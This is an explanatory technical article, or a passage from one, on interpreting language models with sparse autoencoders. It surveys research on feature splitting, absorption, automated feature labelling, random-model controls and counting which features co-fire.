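| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The base64 feature has a low correlation with the text score, probably mostly because the score also counts other long codes that have their own feature.

No neuron closely matches these features. The best match for the Hebrew feature has a correlation of 0.1 with it, and the best match for the base64 feature has 0.18. Bricken and colleagues describe the similarity as minimal for Arabic, where the best-matching neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages that includes only a little Arabic. They also searched the 20 top-activating passages of every neuron and found Arabic script in only one passage for one neuron, so anyone who studied this model neuron by neuron would have missed its representation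 of Arabic.

#### The tokens a feature promotes

The researchers listed the tokens that a feature makes more probable by multiplying its direction by the weights that carry neuron activations into the residual stream, and then by the unembedding matrix. This is much like applying the logit lens to a feature. It works well in a one-layer model because no later layers can change the result.

For the Arabic feature, most tokens have a score near zero. Arabic characters, and tokens that encode the first half of one, form a small separate group with much higher scores. The Arabic features in the two transformers are active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91, but their scores across all tokens have a correlation of only 0.23. The two rankings share the Arabic tokens at the top and little else. The rest is mostly noise, so a long list of promoted tokens would include many that are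 unrelated to the feature.

The words that activate a feature can also be quite different from the words it promotes. One feature is most active on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A reader could reasonably label it "the", "mathematics" or "mathematical nouns", depending on which list they saw.

These scores only predict what the feature does. To test the prediction, Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero while the model processed ordinary text. The model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and its predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts sometimes got better. They also ran the model on the numbers from 1 to 10 with the feature fixed at its highest observed value, and the text it produced fitted their interpretation of the feature. The first test is better evidence that the model uses the feature,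 because it removes the feature's contribution on ordinary text and doesn't force the model into an unusual state.

The 4,096 features capture only part of what the neurons do. When the researchers replaced the neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the neurons provide. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature and its neighbours

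A one-layer model stores very little information about the world, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to the public. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

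One feature in the largest SAE is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It activates more weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. It is also active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the model was given the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

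No simple program can score text for abstract concepts, so the researchers had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 passages by how well each fitted the feature's description. It rated every passage that strongly activated the feature as highly consistent with the description. Sensitivity was harder to measure, because nobody has an unbiased collection of every way to refer to a bridge. Again, the features did not closely match individual neurons. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

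The features whose directions are closest to that of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, measured by cosine, stand for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Further away are Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County, and further still are tourist regions abroad, such as the Isle of Skye. These distances measure association in the model's representations and don't show that the model mentions Alcatraz when it writes about the bridge.

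Bricken and colleagues suspect that features have similar directions mainly because they have similar effects on the output. The base64 features for letters and for digits, for example, promote nearly the same tokens. If they are right, a feature's neighbours may reflect its effect on the output more than where it appears in text.

Two features can also have similar directions without ever interacting. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features as a product of three numbers:

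interaction = cosine between the directions × share of inputs on which both are active × average product of their activations on those inputs

Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.8 but are never active together, so their interaction is zero. Another two have a cosine of 0.1 and are active together on 5% of inputs, where the product of their activations averages 4. Their interaction is 0.1 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.02. A list of neighbours uses only the cosine, so it would rank the first pair far above the second.

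The list can also omit concepts that the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how common it is in the training text. They estimate that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features. The model can still represent such a concept through a combination of broader features.

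To test the effect on behaviour, the researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed activation while Claude answered questions. In one example, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This result supports the feature's name, because the researchers had chosen the name from the text that activates the feature, and the intervention worked in conversations where the feature would normally be inactive. But ten times the maximum is far outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence of the feature's role when Claude answers an ordinary question about San Francisco.

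For comparison, the researchers built directions for a few other concepts by subtracting the model's activations on one or more examples from its activations on others. Most of these directions failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even when the matching SAE feature succeeded. The comparison used very few examples, and later research has found that simpler methods can steer models better than SAEs.

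### What a two-dimensional map of features distorts

Both Anthropic studies include maps drawn with UMAP, a program that plots features in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) drew a similar map of 16,384 features from one of Google's Gemma models. A large part of it covers programming, which they think reflects the training data. The size of a region depends on how many features the SAE has for a topic, which can differ from how much the model uses those features.

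Distances on the map are less reliable than the cosines used to draw it. Each feature in Claude has a direction made up of thousands of numbers, and no flat drawing can preserve all the distances between millions of such directions. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues) gives an example with three features for "music album". Two of them are each other's nearest neighbours by cosine, but UMAP distorts how close they are. UMAP can also place unrelated features side by side, and when a map has thousands of points, many of them overlap.

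Yan and colleagues propose showing only the features that match a chosen set of concepts. They used one set of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and another of 1,683 academic subjects. Their program compares each concept with the written labels of the features in Gemma 2 2B and keeps the features whose labels have a similarity to the concept above 0.5.

Next to the UMAP map, the program draws a network called a ball mapper graph. It covers the selected features with overlapping balls of a certain radius in the original space. Each ball becomes a point in the network, and a line joins two balls that share a feature. A line therefore reflects an overlap in the original space, while features may appear close on a UMAP map only because of how the map was drawn. In one case, a single ball contained features for sugar, honey and bee, which connected the food and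 animal categories.

The proposal makes the display readable but has drawbacks. The lines depend on the chosen radius, just as those in a network of words depend on the cut-off. The selection also depends on automatic labels, which are often unreliable. A search for "fox" kept returning features for Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. A chosen list can also only contain concepts that someone thought of. By browsing, Bricken and colleagues found that their model had a separate feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which nobody would have put on a list. Yan and colleagues give a handful of examples to support their design but don't test whether it leads users to more accurate conclusions.

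### Open SAE collections and Neuronpedia

Outsiders can't train SAEs on Claude because Anthropic keeps its weights private, but they can study many open models. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, hosts SAEs from companies, universities and individual researchers. In October 2026 its collections included Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, Alibaba's Qwen Scope and Fudan University's Llama Scope. The site also had SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and for a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

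Each feature's page shows its top-activating text, the tokens it promotes most, and how often it is active. Users can enter a passage to see where the feature responds, or change the feature's strength and read what the model then writes. They can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by label, or run a passage through a model and list the features most active on it. The second search is safer for finding what a model associates with a passage, because the ranking doesn't depend on the labels.

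### Splitting: one concept, several features

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary can have several in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 in a dictionary of 512 features, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

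Some of the splits reflect real differences in what the model predicts. One of the three base64 features responds mostly to letters, another to single digits, and the third responds to strings that encode ordinary text. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't come before another digit. The model has learned this, and the digit feature promotes other digits much less.

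Other splits are harder to defend as separate concepts. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues think the sparsity penalty may be partly responsible, because activating one feature for "the" in physics incurs a smaller penalty than activating one for "the" and another for physics. But they also think the model itself may use such combinations, because they allow sharper predictions. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, the feature for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while the one for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup".

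Because features split, eleven San Francisco features don't mean that the model has eleven concepts of the city, and a feature's ten nearest neighbours may be ten versions of one concept. Bricken and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because a small dictionary can summarise a large one. But larger dictionaries do more than split the features of smaller ones. Features also merge, and the 4-million-feature SAE for Claude has a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest SAE.

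### Absorption: a specific feature replaces a general one

In the toy example, the activation (3, 4) came from a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, but the "bridge" feature was inactive. The more specific feature replaced it because this made the penalty smaller. Chanin and colleagues described this effect, called *absorption*, in 2024. The general feature seems to mean "bridge" but unpredictably fails to activate on some mentions of bridges.

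Top-activating text doesn't reveal the problem. Every passage on the list for "bridge" would mention a bridge, so the feature would look highly specific. Someone who used it to find every mention of a bridge would miss mentions of one of the most famous bridges, and would discover this only by testing the feature's sensitivity.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example from Gemma 2 2B. In a passage about media ratings, a standard SAE used a general feature for ratings and rankings, which showed signs of absorption by a separate feature for university rankings.

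Their remedy is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. A top level has general features, such as "dog", and each of these has its own small SAE for specific cases, such as "corgi". The small SAE can run only when the general feature is active, so a corgi always activates "dog" as well:

reconstruction = sum over active general features of (general part + one specific part)

The design follows Park and colleagues' account of categories. Nava and Wyart later reproduced the right angles in that account from a simple curve fitted to word counts. The design needs the geometry to exist but doesn't depend on its cause, so their finding doesn't undermine it.

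Muchane and colleagues trained both kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B on multilingual Wikipedia text. They tested absorption with the task of identifying a word's first letter, which should need only one feature per letter. If a feature for words beginning with S does not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" has absorbed it, the information about the first letter has to come from elsewhere. The hierarchical SAE showed less absorption, and its absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger.

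They also looked for duplicate features in different languages, such as one for English full stops and another for French full stops. They translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active features at the end of each version.

| Languages | Features shared out of 8, standard SAE | Features shared out of 8, hierarchical SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English and French | 3.1 | 3.8 |
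| English and Spanish | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| English and German | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| French and Spanish | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The improvement is consistent but small, at less than one extra shared feature out of eight. Even a perfect SAE might not reach eight, because a translation can end on a different word from the original. The hierarchical SAE also rebuilt activations more accurately, partly because it has more features in total. Muchane and colleagues acknowledge that some features remain hard to interpret and that reconstruction is far from perfect.

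Another proposal, the Matryoshka SAE, keeps a single flat dictionary but is trained so that some groups of features represent general concepts and others represent more specific ones.

### Curved concepts cut into pieces

A hierarchy doesn't help with concepts that vary continuously. The months, for example, lie on a circle, but each SAE feature is a single direction. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and a feature points towards April, with a bias of −0.6. Its activation is 0.4 for April, 0.27 for March and May, and zero for every other month. Its top-activating text would suggest the label "spring months". Three more features, centred on January, July and October, would cover the rest of the year, but none of the four would show that the months form a circle.

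Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this kind of *tiling* in Llama 3.1 8B. They use "manifold" to mean a curved shape on which the activations for a concept lie. They first confirmed that the model uses such shapes. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

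They then trained five types of SAE on the same layer. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would be active for the whole curve, and their changing strengths would give the position on it. None of the five types did this. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions, and several features covered the same stretch. On the curve for years, most of the SAEs had features that were each active for years ending in a particular digit, and others that indicated the decade. The digit features may come from how the model splits numbers into tokens, as with the years in Gemma.

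Tiling could explain why changing a single feature often has erratic effects. Pushing an activation far along the "April" direction moves it off the circle, to a point that doesn't correspond to any month. Tiling could also explain why two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features, because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

It is also a problem for neighbour lists. Bhalla and colleagues took the three best features for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) and checked whether different measures grouped them by concept. The cosine between directions, which Templeton and colleagues used to find the bridge's neighbours, failed to separate the groups. Measures based on which features are active together did better. This test used only nine features and doesn't contradict the sensible neighbours that Templeton and colleagues found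 for places, but it shows that features can belong to the same concept without having similar directions.

Bhalla and colleagues used one of the better measures to recover the groups for temperature, colours and political bias without specifying them in advance. They also found an unexpected group that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. They still call the method a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups, and they argue that future methods should learn whole curves from the start.

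## Naming a sparse feature, and testing the names on random models

The name of a sparse feature usually comes from a list of passages or words, and different lists can lead to different names.

### What a feature's page shows

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a guide to the site, uses feature 650 from an SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small as its example and calls it the "Measurement" feature. These are the main items on such a page, with invented contents:

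| Item | Contents for a measurement feature | What the item measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top activations | "a board 12 inches long", "3 metres of rope" | Text on which the feature is most active |
| Positive logits | long, tall, wide | Tokens whose scores the feature's direction raises |
| Negative logits | whom, Mr | Tokens whose scores it lowers |
| Activation density | 0.2% | Share of sampled tokens on which the feature is active |
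| Explanation | "units of measurement" | A second model's summary of the top activations |

For many features, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 wrote the explanation from the top activations, so it describes the text that activates the feature rather than the feature's effect. Strengthening the feature in this example would make the model write "long" and "tall", which are not units. A token appears among the negative logits because its row in the unembedding matrix points away from the feature's direction, so it need not be an opposite in meaning.

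At a density of 0.2%, the feature is active on 20,000 of every 10 million tokens, so a list of its top 20 passages shows only the strongest 0.1% of those activations.

An explanation can also be broader than its evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature from Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. The feature's top three passages mention an "Economic Development Transportation Fund", an "Economic Development Authority" and an "Economic Development Corporation", and it is active on "Development" in all three. The explanation begins "Nouns and phrases related to economic concepts, development, and business". A narrower name, such as "the word 'Development' in the names of public bodies", fits these passages just as well. Testing the feature on sentences about child development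 or trade policy would help to decide between the two names.

### Names from activating text and names from output tokens

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares names that GPT-4o mini wrote from three kinds of list.

1. *Activating text* is the usual list of top passages.
2. *Vocabulary projection* applies the logit lens to the feature's direction. The list has the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
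3. *Token change* needs two runs of the model on 32 short random prompts, one normal and one with the feature fixed at a high value. The list has the 20 tokens whose logits rise most on average and the 20 whose logits fall most.

Unlike the projection, token change includes effects through later layers.

They named 9,600 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and 2,560 neurons from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each name in two ways. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the name and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The name passed if the first five activated the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature amplified. Given the name, GPT-4o mini then had to tell these texts from two other sets, produced by amplifying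 unrelated features. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

| Source of the name | Input test, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activating text | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 74.0% | 54.9% |

Names from activating text better predicted what activates a feature, and names from output tokens better predicted what the feature does. Names based on all three lists generally did better on both tests than names from any single source. The input test is lenient because a name passes if the activating sentences score even slightly higher, so 85.6% doesn't mean the names are precise.

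A feature's activating text and its vocabulary projection can suggest different concepts. One Gemma feature was named "References to political events and milestones" based on its activating text, but its vocabulary projection suggested days, weeks, weekends and months. Both could be right if the feature responds to a political event and helps the model write when the event happened.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, described a clearer case in 2024. A feature in one of its Pythia models is active on a jumble of function words and punctuation marks, so Llama 3 70B generated the explanation that there was no interesting pattern. But the tokens the feature promotes most are "her", "she" and "herself". The feature evidently makes the model more likely to output a female pronoun, which a list of the tokens that activate it would not show.

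Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the text-based and projection-based names of 100 Gemma features by hand. The two names were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the projection-based name was broader than the text-based one. For the remaining 13, the names had no clear relation. The comparison included only names that had passed both tests, so bad naming is unlikely to explain all the disagreements.

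Output tokens can also help with features that have no recorded activating text. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the features showed no activity in Neuronpedia's data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts from the output tokens of such "dead" features and activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in the feed-forward layers. A recorded density of zero may therefore mean only that the sampled text didn't activate the feature. In most successful cases, a prompt containing a start-of-text marker and one token was enough. Such prompts never occur in ordinary text, so these results may be weak evidence of how the features behave there.

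Output tokens can't describe a feature that tracks something there is no word for, such as a token's position in the passage.

The labeling method that takes the least compute uses no second model. A program records the feature's activation on a large sample of text and uses the five tokens with the highest activation as the label. This works well when the feature responds to particular words. But for a feature that responds to "the" in mathematical writing, the label would be "the" five times, or "the" and some stray tokens if the program removes repeats.

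### How a second model scores an explanation

Most scoring methods treat an explanation as a prediction of when the feature will be active. EleutherAI compared several:

| Method | Task for the scoring model |
| --- | --- |
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation on every token |
| Detection | Pick out the passages that activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature |
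| Generation | Write new passages that should activate the feature |

Simulation is the oldest of these methods and the most expensive. Scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini, on five examples each, would have cost about $4,700 by simulation and $125 by detection or fuzzing. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score.

EleutherAI illustrates the main weakness with a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test uses 50 passages that activate this feature, 30 with "don't stop" and 20 with "won't stop", plus 50 random passages. The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the scoring model could still get all 100 right because random passages rarely contain the word. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, so it would miss the 20 "won't stop" passages and score 80%. If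 the random passages were replaced with 50 that contain "stop" in other contexts, the broad explanation would drop to 50% and the narrow one would still score 80%.

A high score therefore shows that an explanation separates the feature's passages from unrelated text, which is easy when the feature is rare. When EleutherAI tested explanations by generation instead, with a model writing passages from each one, many produced no passage that activated the feature. Probably either the explanation left out some necessary context or the model wasn't good enough at writing the passages.

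Explanations based only on the top-activating passages were too narrow to cover weaker activations, so they scored worse than explanations based on passages from the whole range of activations.

### Several names for one feature

A single name can't describe a polysemantic feature, which has several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a method that gives each feature five names. The method takes 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a feature's activations, groups them into five clusters by meaning, and has Gemini 1.5 Pro name each cluster. The average similarity between the five names shows whether the feature has one meaning or several. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier researchers had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, responded to several different concepts.

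To test a name, the researchers had a model write ten passages about the concept and compared the feature's activation on these and on 1,000 random passages. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a concept passage activates the feature more than a random one does, so a useless name scores about 0.5.

| Features | Best earlier method | PRISM, average of five names | PRISM, best of five names |
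| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

In the last column, PRISM gets five chances per feature, while the earlier methods get one. With only ten concept passages, chance alone can shift a score by about 0.09 in either direction, so the best of five meaningless names would average about 0.61. GPT-2 XL's result is far above that, and Llama's is somewhat above it. PRISM shows no advantage on the SAE features, and on Gemma the existing Neuronpedia labels did better.

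That is roughly what we would expect if SAE features have fewer meanings than neurons. PRISM always makes five clusters, so it splits even a feature with one meaning. It gave one Gemma feature five names that all referred to time in different contexts. The Gemma features were the most consistent of the four groups on the similarity measure.

### Explanations for a model that has learned nothing

If good explanation scores reflect concepts that a model has learned, they should fall when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

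| Version | What the researchers changed |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | Nothing |
| Random, including embeddings | Replaced all weights with random numbers of similar size |
| Random, except embeddings | Replaced all weights but the embedding and unembedding matrices |
| Untrained | Used the model's weights from before its training began |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred |

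Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, in which explanation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Some other common measures, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activations, also did not clearly distinguish the trained and random versions. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two model sizes the researchers checked.

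A random transformer can produce features with sensible explanations because its input already has structure. Every occurrence of "papers" starts with the same vector, which the residual stream carries forward through the random layers. Random weights don't necessarily destroy the structure either. If an activation x is the sum of a few directions, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives the sum of the same number of new directions:

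x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, so Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂)

An SAE can find the new directions much as it would have found the old ones. The noise control removes the fixed link between a token and its vector, and the scores collapse, which supports this account. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more.

### The reply about single-token features

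Some researchers reply that the random models score well only because of features that respond to a single token, which are easy to explain and score. Bricken and colleagues had found many such features in their random one-layer model and could make little sense of its other features.

The examples that Heap and colleagues published fit this reply. In two of them, the passages that activate a feature share a token but not a concept. One feature from a random model is most active on "Stark" in passages about the city of Starkville, a lighting firm called Stark Raving Solutions and the comic-book hero Tony Stark. Another responds to "trainers" in passages about sports coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

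The explanations for them were often poor. The one for "Stark" described people or entities with authority over something, and the one for "lat" began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The five-token label would have been easier to produce and more accurate.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

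entropy = −sum of [p × log2 p]

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token, measured across its top passages. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to "inches", "feet", "miles" and "metres" has an entropy of 2 bits.

Entropy was generally lower in the random models than in the trained ones. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but the features in the random models did not become more complex with depth. In random versions of Pythia-6.9b, the features with the lowest entropy tended to have the best explanation scores. The trained version also had some features with high entropy and good scores, as one would expect of features for concepts that many words can express.

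So the data largely support the reply as an explanation of why random models score well. But we still can't tell from the average score whether an SAE has found concepts or tokens. Trained models have single-token features too. EleutherAI tested for them in GPT-2 by placing an activating token among 19 random tokens and checking whether the feature still responded. A substantial share of the features in the early layers did. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) used SAE features to divide a model's mathematical reasoning into phases, and found that the divisions mostly followed individual words rather than steps in the argument.

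Chess is a useful comparison because no single token in a game's record stands for an idea such as a knight fork. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study that used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random instead. They also tested SAEs on artificial data, where they knew the right answer.

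Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was built from a set of 3,200 features with random directions, with about 20 features active at a time. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones. A true feature counted as found if some SAE feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it. The test covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the most active features for every activation, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, and JumpReLU sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero.

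| Design | Features found, all equally common | Features found, some much rarer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations but found almost exclusively the most common features. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the rest. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variation. Differences in frequency can't explain this result. It occurred because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions allow many wrong combinations that come close to the right sum.

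The true features were active independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. TopK again did best on another artificial data set, in which the features were correlated.

For the test on real activations, the researchers trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Besides a normal SAE, they trained three restricted ones. One had fixed random directions. In another, each direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The third kept its random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active.

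GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 features per SAE, which were scored by having it predict which of 100 passages activated each feature. Two other tests didn't use explanations. Probing picks the one feature that best detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures its accuracy (guessing gives 0.50). Causal editing copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as the language spoken there.

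These are the results for the BatchTopK design:

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explanations scored 0.87 for the SAE with directions kept near random and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The paper's abstract also reports 0.69 for a restricted SAE and 0.72 for the fully trained one on probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 on editing. The 0.69 comes from a different restricted SAE, and no single restricted SAE came that close to the fully trained one on every test. Across designs, layers and models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

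The SAE that scored 0.87 is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point. This is a strong resemblance, since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any starting point, but this doesn't rule out partial matches. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a partial match of only 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so partial matches probably don't account for all of the performance on those two tests.

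The encoder of that SAE was trained, and an explanation describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, so a good score is not surprising. The SAE with the random encoder is a better control for names, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. The explanation score can therefore detect a random activation pattern, but it barely depends on whether the feature's direction is right. That direction matters to anyone who picks a feature by name to change the model's behaviour.

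Some random features will also match a concept by luck when there are tens of thousands to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues' examples from the restricted SAEs include expressions about future events and deadlines, and words for kindness. These are clearly not single-token features, but they came from the best-scoring of the 200. The researchers didn't measure how often the rest responded to just one token, so it is unclear how far the reply about single-token features applies here.

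### Training the same SAE twice

A name is more useful if another SAE trained on the same model would contain the same feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Features also differed between seeds in two other models and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with the older sparsity penalty, although TopK did best on the artificial data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

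The other 70% aren't necessarily noise. Suppose the activations for some concept spread evenly over a plane. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the SAEs would seem to share no features even though they cover the same plane.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports this pattern across several models and SAE designs. The features that changed with the seed tended to lie in regions that stayed the same. Individually, they contributed little to reconstructing the activations or to the model's predictions; most of the contribution to both came from the stable features.

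The unstable features mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular spellings, rather than to meanings. Such features are probably among the easiest to explain, so a feature can have an accurate name and a high explanation score and still be missing from the next SAE someone trains.

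## Counting which sparse features fire together

Church and Hanks could count only words, but many properties of a text, such as sarcasm or a narrative style, have no word of their own. Some sparse features respond to such properties. Counting how often two features *co-fire*, meaning that both are active in the same text, can therefore reveal associations between things the text never names. The results also depend on the SAE, because it determines which features can be counted.

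### One vector per document

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count features in large collections of text. They run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, which the company Goodfire had trained on chatbot conversations. For each feature, they keep the highest activation on any token in the document. In this invented example, a document has six tokens:

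| Feature | The | dragon | called | him | an | idiot | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| story | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| insult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The document's vector begins (2.1, 3.0) and has one number for every feature in the SAE. The two features co-fire in this document, although they are never active on the same token.

These vectors can capture how a text is written as well as its topic. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary text-embedding model returned a document about repetitive loops, while the search using feature vectors returned one that kept repeating the same French words.

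Taking the maximum favours long documents, because a feature has more chances to fire in them. Suppose two unrelated features each fire at random on 0.2% of tokens. Each then fires in about 10% of 50-token documents and 63% of 500-token documents. In a collection with equal numbers of both, the two features fire in the same document 55% more often than chance predicts, only because the documents differ in length.

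Llama processes the documents but need not have written them, so the counts measure association in the text, as represented by Llama's features, and are weak evidence of how Llama itself would use the concepts.

### From document counts to a score

Counting requires a yes-or-no answer for each feature in each document. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 chatbot answers and treats any activation above zero as a yes:

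| | Insult feature active | Insult feature inactive | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Story feature active | 150 | 250 | 400 |
| Story feature inactive | 100 | 4,500 | 4,600 |
| Total | 250 | 4,750 | 5,000 |

If the features were independent, they would co-fire in 400 × 250 / 5,000 = 20 documents. They co-fire in 150, which is 7.5 times as many, so the PMI is log2 7.5, or 2.9 bits. Jiang and colleagues use normalised PMI, which divides the PMI by −log2(150 / 5,000), or 5.1 bits. The result here is 0.57.

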